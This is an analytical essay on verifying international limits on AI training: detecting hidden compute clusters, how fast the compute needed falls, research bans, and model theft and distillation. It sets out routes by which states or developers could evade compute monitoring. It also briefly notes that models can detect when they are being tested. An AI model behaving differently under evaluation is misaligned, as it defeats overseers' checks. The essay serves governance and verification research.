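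Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of such methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites. Companies already do this between large datacenters, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. In decentralised training, volunteers pool their chips without a central coordinator. A secret state project would be distributed, but most of the public evidence about training over slow connections comes from volunteer projects.

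So far, the volunteers' models have been small. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster. By the usual formula, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or what two H100s could do in a year. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger run, which Rahman estimates at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about what 38 H100s could do in a year.

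Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimates that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. A state could gather them more easily, because it could buy them or take them from its own companies.

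Rahman estimated what a determined developer would need to complete a training run within two years if no site exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which their proposed ban begins, would need two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

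Most of the compute in the largest run would be wasted, because small sites have too little memory for a model of the right size and the developer would have to train a smaller one for far too long. The result would be about as good as a conventional model trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are uncertain, because the largest published run used about 200 times less compute than 10^26 FLOP.

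Kryś and colleagues worry about a simpler form of evasion, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report it. Cloud companies might recognise split runs by checking customers' identities, monitoring workloads and sharing information with one another, but Kryś and colleagues consider work on these methods preliminary and want it to speed up. They add that splitting a run doesn't reduce the compute it needs, so controls on chips still matter.

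Rahman rated six countermeasures separately for private groups and for states:

| Countermeasure | Against a private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
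| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

Rahman recommends the last four. Limits on internet speed would have to be so severe that the public would not accept them. Location checks would time a chip's replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Many chips already in use cannot support these checks.

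Limiting each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would reduce the largest model that fits at one site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would also require more technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

None of the six rates "high" against a state, although Rahman thinks a combination of them, together with ordinary intelligence work, could still expose a hidden project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, and warns that leading training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

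### What electricity meters can reveal

The best reason to doubt that warning comes from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and it does so day and night. Most businesses use far less at night. Parshall found that only 0.8% of 796 measured buildings averaging more than 50 kW had a load nearly as steady as an AI cluster's. If that share held for all 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW, inspectors would have fewer than 8,000 to check.

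This contradicts Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect a steady 100 kW load to go unnoticed among millions of commercial customers. Parshall's argument is stronger where inspectors can read the meters, because it is based on measurements of real buildings, though the sample wasn't representative.

Utilities have also detected hidden electricity use before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to about 4,000 sites that each drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with customers' meter readings.

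A small cluster is harder to find if it shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 chips in this way, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of them. This is fewer than Rahman's 4,700 because Parshall revised Rahman's simulator, assumed faster connections and, for this estimate, set aside the memory limit, which would raise the figure to about 300. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of the 235,000 sites at random each year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

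Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of success. If the developer hid small clusters only at much larger sites, inspectors would need about 40,000 visits a year.

For a hidden site, *I* in the earlier inequality becomes the time it takes to find the site, rather than the interval between inspections. A search with a 95% chance of success over two years has about a 53% chance of success in the first six months and 78% in the first year. The developer would gain little by hurrying, because finishing in six months instead of two years would require about four times as many sites. The same number of visits per year would then still give about a 95% chance of finding one before the run ended.

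Finding one site might not stop the project, because some distributed methods can continue after losing a site. Parshall also assumes that an inspector who visits the right address always recognises the cluster.

The larger problem for MAIM is that Parshall studied the American grid, where inspectors could trust the meters, and left out sites that generate their own power. A government hiding a project from a rival would control both the meters and access to the buildings. Parshall's result therefore suggests that states could police companies on their own territory, but it provides little evidence about whether they could find each other's secret projects.

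A state would also not need to split its chips into groups of 16. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster draws about 6 MW and is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Twenty of them could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, with far smaller losses than thousands of tiny sites would have. They add that the amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold ten times as much compute in five years as it can now.

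Even 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be less than a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If a bid for dominance takes as much compute as the leading companies have, a state would have to hide a gigawatt or more of compute, either in a few conspicuous places or in hundreds of small ones with thousands of staff. If AI research can accelerate with much less compute, a few clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents each might be enough, and satellites alone probably wouldn't find them in time.

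### How to test it

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for red-team exercises, in which people try to defeat a verification regime before anyone relies on it. For hidden chips, one team could set up clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents at secret locations while another searched for them with satellite images, power data, sales records and interviews. The organisers wouldn't need to buy all the chips, because electric heaters could imitate most of the power draw and waste heat.

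The most useful result would be how many weeks each discovery took, since a rival needs to know that to judge whether it could still intervene. The searchers should also record how many innocent sites they accused. A few successes would prove little. Finding ten out of ten hidden clusters would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is at least 74%, while finding 30 out of 30 would raise that minimum to 90%.

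The organisers would have to run the trial twice: once with help from utilities, to test how well a state could find violators at home, and once without utility data or access to buildings, to test what a rival could find from outside. Intelligence agencies could run the second version in secret, but a government confident in its methods would have reason to publish the success rate as a deterrent, without revealing the methods.

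## How fast the compute needed falls, and whether limits on research could slow it

Algorithmic progress can make a hidden cluster dangerous even if its owner never adds a chip. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years, which 33 H100s could perform in a year. If it falls 20-fold a year, the requirement will reach that level in less than two years. Researchers have argued for both rates.

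### How researchers measure the fall

The simplest way to measure how fast the compute needed falls is to pick a level of ability and track the smallest training run that reaches it. If the first model to reach a certain test score took 10^25 FLOP, and another reached it a year later with 5 × 10^23, the requirement fell 20-fold. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. The median across ability levels was a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted average gave about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

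The interval is so wide partly because many developers don't publish their training compute, so a single model can change the result enormously. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by an implausible factor of 244 million in a year.

The other common method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems, relating ability to compute and release date. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. Their figure covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems.

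Comparing AI models over long periods is difficult because a test that challenges one generation is often too easy for the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. It assumes that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, more on easier tests and less on harder ones. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through the tests they share with other models. The resulting estimates of how fast the compute needed falls are higher than the 2024 estimate.

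| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining and some post-training | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2×–400× across the methods |
| MIRI (2025) | Pretraining and some post-training | 20× | 2×–200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2×–50× |

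All of these estimates could be badly wrong. The 2024 statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress.

Scher measured how fast others catch up with an ability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than going first, because the developer knows the goal is possible and can distil the leading model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A project has no teacher to copy if it wants an ability that no model has reached. The fast estimates therefore apply to a state trying to match its rival's existing model, and probably overstate how quickly a project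 using a hidden cluster could overtake everyone.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods to find out where the historical gains came from. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to match a weak transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. They estimated that this advantage, which grew with scale, would be several hundredfold at the compute levels typical of notable models in 2023.

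Most of the other changes tested gave less than a twofold gain each, at any scale. Developers also learned to train smaller models on more data for the same compute, and the gain from this change did depend on scale. Total estimated progress from 2012 to 2023 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and this rebalancing together accounted for 88% of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

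This affects how inspectors should read the historical rate, because the gap between transformers and LSTMs widens as training runs grow. Someone who measures progress against an LSTM will record a gain every year, even if nobody invents anything. But inspectors care about the compute needed to reach a fixed ability with the best known method, which will not have changed. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

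For a hidden cluster that cannot expand, the compute needed may fall more slowly than the headline figures. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the study, which put the total gain at 21,400-fold. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer a rough check. They trained small models on each year's best public data with each year's best public methods, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, also about 1.9-fold a year.

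This is only limited reassurance, because a cluster that is small by the standards of today's leading companies is still large enough to benefit from the scale-dependent methods that developers already know. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed performs 10^18 FLOP in about 42 minutes. In a year, a thousand of them would provide nearly a thousand times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for 2023. The owner of such a cluster couldn't easily discover the next scale-dependent method, though, because it might look unimpressive until someone tried it on a much larger cluster.

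The experiments also cover only pretraining, and Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved a good deal with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models more than large ones. If so, progress from data selection favours developers with fewer chips.

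### How long a chip count stays useful

These rates make it possible to estimate a validity period for a certificate that allows for some hidden chips. Let *D* be the compute that a dangerous training run needs today, *F* the compute that a hidden cluster can perform in a year, and *g* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years, the requirement is *D*/*g*^*t*. The cluster becomes dangerous when this equals *F*, so the validity period in years is

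*t* = ln(*D*/*F*)/ln(*g*).

Nobody knows *D*. The table assumes 10^27 FLOP and uses the earlier formula for what hidden chips can do in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents | 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents | Time lost if *D* is really 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 6.8 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 3× | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 11 months | 1 year |
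| 20× | 1.5 years | 8 months | 9 months |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 6 months | 7 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column shows how much the results depend on the guess about *D*. If a dangerous run needs only 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could already complete one within a year, and a certificate that accepted the possibility of such a cluster would be worthless from the start.

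Some of the formula's assumptions make the periods too long. It assumes steady progress, but one discovery can bring several years' worth at once. It assumes that the hidden cluster never grows. If the cluster doubled in size every year, the four years in the second row would shrink to 2.4. It also assumes that the project trains a model from scratch, when it might start from a stolen or exempt one.

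Other omissions make the periods too short. The hidden project may not learn about better methods if their inventors keep them secret. It also needs chips for experiments and for running the finished model. The training run would take up to a year after the cluster became large enough, and someone might find the project during that time.

The table leaves out progress at the declared datacenters, which is its most important omission for a regime like MAIM. As they progress, a bid for dominance takes a better model each year, so *D* rises and the certificate lasts longer than the table suggests. This doesn't help with abilities that are dangerous no matter who else has them, and it wouldn't help much if an agreement had frozen the declared datacenters.

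Falling compute requirements do not by themselves make certificates useless, because even the shortest period in the table, six months, is longer than the 74 days that inspection, analysis and sabotage took in the earlier example. But governments do need to set a date for revising the threshold. If a treaty fixed its compute threshold for ten years, the threshold would stop being useful before the ten years ended at every rate in the table.

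### Whether progress has sped up

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

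This isn't an estimate of *g*, because loss falls both when developers improve their methods and when they use more compute, and the published figures don't separate the two. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks there is an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and a larger supply of chips at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which is consistent with this account. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

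If gw is right, part of the jump is a one-off, and extrapolating it would be wrong. But the jump would still be a problem for inspectors, because it would mean a laboratory can store up improvements for two years and release them all at once. A validity period based on average progress would not allow for that.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures because he wants laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Such a limit would appeal to anyone who worries about certificates going out of date because, unlike a compute threshold, it would restrict how well a model predicts text, however little compute went into training it.

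However, loss covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and supports shared measures, but warns that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A loss limit would give laboratories a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Inspectors would also need access to each model to test it, so they could apply the limit only to projects they knew about.

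### Weeks or years

The calculation so far assumes that people continue to do much of the research. An intelligence recursion could make *g* much larger, and the dispute over whether a rival would have time to respond is mainly about how much larger.

Economists usually describe the feedback using the returns to software research, *r*, defined so that doubling all the research ever done makes AI software 2^*r* times as efficient. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI systems work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

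Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, which is a doubling every 110 days. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people, the first doubling would take 11 days. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would then take.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 years |
| 0.7 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 110 days |
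| 1.2 | 69 days |
| 2 | 36 days |

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain, according to Epoch AI. The evidence therefore cannot rule out either a few weeks or several years. Epoch AI also thinks the estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. Many use the old figure of threefold progress a year, and a higher figure would raise *r*. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes *r* too high because an AI working on a fixed number of chips could not repeat those gains. Epoch AI's author considers a software explosion less likely than before looking into the question, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%.

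Forethought is less sure that the second error makes an explosion less likely. Larger runs may allow kinds of improvement that nobody could have found at smaller scales. If so, an AI that started its research with today's clusters might find more to improve than the historical record suggests.

Training time also makes it harder for AI to improve itself recursively within weeks. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If each generation of AI needs such a run, a few generations will take at least a year. An AI might avoid the wait by improving post-training or running existing models more cheaply, but it is unclear how much progress either would allow.

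Observers can't yet settle the matter by watching the laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, when AI did little of the research. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and many people credited AI coding assistants. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The evidence that AI helps individual researchers is better. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Starting from that figure, Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have probably more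 than doubled what each researcher can do. However, doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of progress if they are short of chips.

The two camps' timelines are also closer than they sound. Hendrycks and Khoja spoke of months to years. In MIRI's draft international agreement, Scher and colleagues, including Abecassis, expect AI research done by AI to produce substantially superhuman systems in "months or a few years". MIRI's case for acting early rests more on how hard it is to recognise the start of a recursion than on a belief that it would be over in weeks.

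If recursive self-improvement sped up research tenfold and the results reached the hidden cluster, each certificate's validity period in the earlier table would shrink to a tenth. Four years would become less than five months, and six months would become 18 days, which is too short for the inspection cycle described earlier.

### MIRI's case for limiting research as well

If better methods are what make certificates expire, governments could try to slow the search for better methods. This is the position of MIRI's researchers, who argue that limits on chips will last only if states limit research too. Their draft agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and not merely to deter one state from getting ahead. It has two thresholds:

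- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval and nobody would monitor them.

Scher and colleagues set the upper threshold low, at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute they estimate DeepSeek-R1 took. They did so because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expect better methods to make runs of that size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

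The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, anyone could match today's largest permitted model after 4.2 years with a run too small to need approval. If it fell 20-fold a year, this would take a year and a half. Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds and monitoring smaller clusters, but only for a limited time. To keep pace with a threefold yearly fall, the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites would have to shrink to a single chip in two and a half years, or in 11 months if the fall were 20-fold. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

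Another of their reasons is that progress can come in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold in one step, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also argue that researchers might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute, in which case counting chips would reveal little. Barnett, also at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That timing is plausible only if progress is near the top of the estimated range or the hidden clusters are large. At slower rates, chip limits alone might work for several years.

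Such limits would be hard to verify because AI research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's June 2026 study, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

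Scher therefore looks mainly at people, code and large training runs. The study lists 28 measures, with eight against secret projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for monitored chips and three to stop dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Five of the 28 are ways to prevent violations rather than detect them. For declared organisations, Scher favours AI inspectors similar to those Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. Governments could also station auditors in the laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

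One measure is for inspectors to review the code of every training run on the large clusters they monitor. A secret group might develop a better training method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors found a method that nobody had published or declared, they would know that someone had done forbidden research. This would stop a group with 8 chips from using its method on 10,000 borrowed ones, but it wouldn't stop a state that had a large hidden cluster of its own.

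Inspectors could also test declared models for improvements that the permitted methods and compute could not explain. Scher is cautious about such tests because researchers cannot accurately predict how capable a model will be, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would make each validity period ten times as long, so the period of a year and a half at a 20-fold rate would become 15 years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because research already done would keep yielding improvements and a government running a secret project would exempt its own researchers. But that project would no longer have a steady supply of ideas from published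 papers.

### The case against research limits

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept them only because they think the alternative is worse. Researchers would have to submit plans for approval and might go to prison for running a banned experiment. Inspectors might read their messages and code. Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Poorly drafted rules could also stop harmless work, because it is often impossible to know what an experiment will lead to. Patel and Han's results suggest the rules would have to cover training data too, in which case officials would need to decide which improvements to a collection of text were illegal.

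Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously than an agreement would. They want narrow rules, with exceptions for products such as self-driving cars, and point out that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because American law makes information about weapon design secret from the moment someone produces it, but few people have a commercial reason to produce any. AI research is spread across universities, companies and public code repositories, and the same methods often improve both dangerous and harmless systems.

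Forethought questions whether limits on research would be worth having. If most of the important methods work well only at large scale, a cap on training runs already prevents much of the progress that a research ban is meant to stop. MIRI argued that a ban is needed partly because the compute required falls threefold each year, but that rate may be too high for runs of a fixed size. If governments instead let training runs keep growing, the ban would probably fail, because good methods become easier to notice as runs get larger. Even a clumsy version of the transformer would now beat an LSTM by a margin too large to overlook.

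The second half of that argument is awkward for MAIM, whose proponents want ordinary AI development to continue. Under MAIM, declared clusters would keep growing and their owners would keep finding better methods, and a ban on research would be hardest to enforce in those conditions. The first half is less persuasive, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the runs on which Forethought bases its slower rate. Forethought thinks recent advances in reinforcement learning probably depend on scale in the same way, but admits that there is no conclusive evidence.

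A ban would also have to begin before AI systems can do research by themselves. At present, only thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models, so governments could interview many of them and notice if a group disappeared into a secret programme. Once AI can do the work, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so even interviewing every researcher in the world would not show whether the research had stopped.

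## What a leaked or copied model gives its holder

A secret project that could never train a leading model might still obtain one by stealing it from a rival or keeping an undeclared copy of one from its own country. How much this weakens a certificate depends on how often models and their abilities leak, and on what someone with only a few chips can do with them.

### Copying a model and proving it is gone

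The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, according to Barnett. Copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and just over two hours at 1 gigabit a second. A few models are larger, including Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Stored at 16 bits per weight, it would fill 5.6 terabytes and take 75 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. At 4 bits per weight, it would take 19 minutes.

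Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. By the formula used for hidden clusters, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would take more than five years to do the computation used to train GPT-5. If its owner stole a finished model instead, they could be running it within days.

Barnett also argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Training spreads the weights across many chips, and developers save many versions along the way, so there is no single original to destroy. Even a tamper-proof log of the training run would not prove that every copy was gone, because someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an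 unsolved problem.

A government that gave up a dangerous model could not prove it had done so, so it would get little credit and have less incentive to disarm. Barnett concludes that states should prevent the training of such models. If one appears, they should at least monitor what its developer's chips are running and watch for weights leaving the site, although a copy may have left before the monitoring began.

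### Theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers' security may not hold up against sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a theft leaves the original file in place and an intelligence agency that had stolen weights would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

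*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how outsiders reportedly gained access in 2026 to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Access gives outsiders less than a copy would, because the owner can cut off access but cannot recall a copied file.

The standard study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. It identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was one of its authors. It also defined five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes as follows:

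| Security level | Attacks that a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those attackers |

Laboratories don't publish their security level. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. This is one specialist's impression, but the companies' own documents give little reason to think their security is much better. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it cited RAND's view that protection against the strongest state attackers is "currently not possible"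 and would need help from national security agencies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy lists level 4 among its recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from what the company will do alone.

Google DeepMind's framework takes a similar position. It recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This condition is convenient for the company, but it is also sensible, because if five laboratories have models of similar ability, a thief will target the one with the worst security, and the precautions of the other four will achieve little. A rival state assessing the risk of a leak would therefore have to examine every laboratory near the frontier of AI capability, including those without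 a certificate.

Security levels measure protection against people acting without the owner's permission. Even level 5 would not prevent a government from keeping a hidden copy of its own laboratory's model, because the government would not need to break in. For a rival relying on a certificate, this is more worrying than theft.

### Distillation

Distillation is much better documented than theft, because someone who wants to train a model on another model's answers has to ask for them, usually millions of times. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way.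 When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month.

In a later, larger case, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day.

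On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's detailed account, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies replied to questions from the press, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

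All of these figures come from the accusers. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. The advisory relies partly on what companies had already disclosed. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are probably sound, since Anthropic can count them in its own records. It is harder to establish how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

The advisory says that distillation contributed to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and that the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the distillation data. If so, R1 is weaker evidence for the power of better algorithms than many people thought in January 2025. But most of the American models the advisory lists as DeepSeek's targets came out after R1, so although they may have helped with later versions, they cannot explain R1's surprising results.

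Kimi K3 is a better test of what distillation can do, because the agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that it performed well below the newest closed models at cyberattack tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because a student model learns mainly from the questions its developer thought to ask, but Moonshot may simply have had fewer chips. The White House's Michael Kratsios said only that distilled models "appear to match" American ones, in April remarks reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

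Distillation is easier for inspectors to detect than weight theft, because it requires training a new model, while someone who steals weights can skip the training. Anthropic notes that distillation at scale takes advanced chips, so inspectors who were recording the work of those chips would have a chance to notice it.

### Open release

Many developers publish their weights, so anyone can get a model that is a few months behind the best. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured this lag, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates.

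| What the testers compared | Published or tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's set of tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Best open models, on Epoch AI's overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, on UK AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open models, on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
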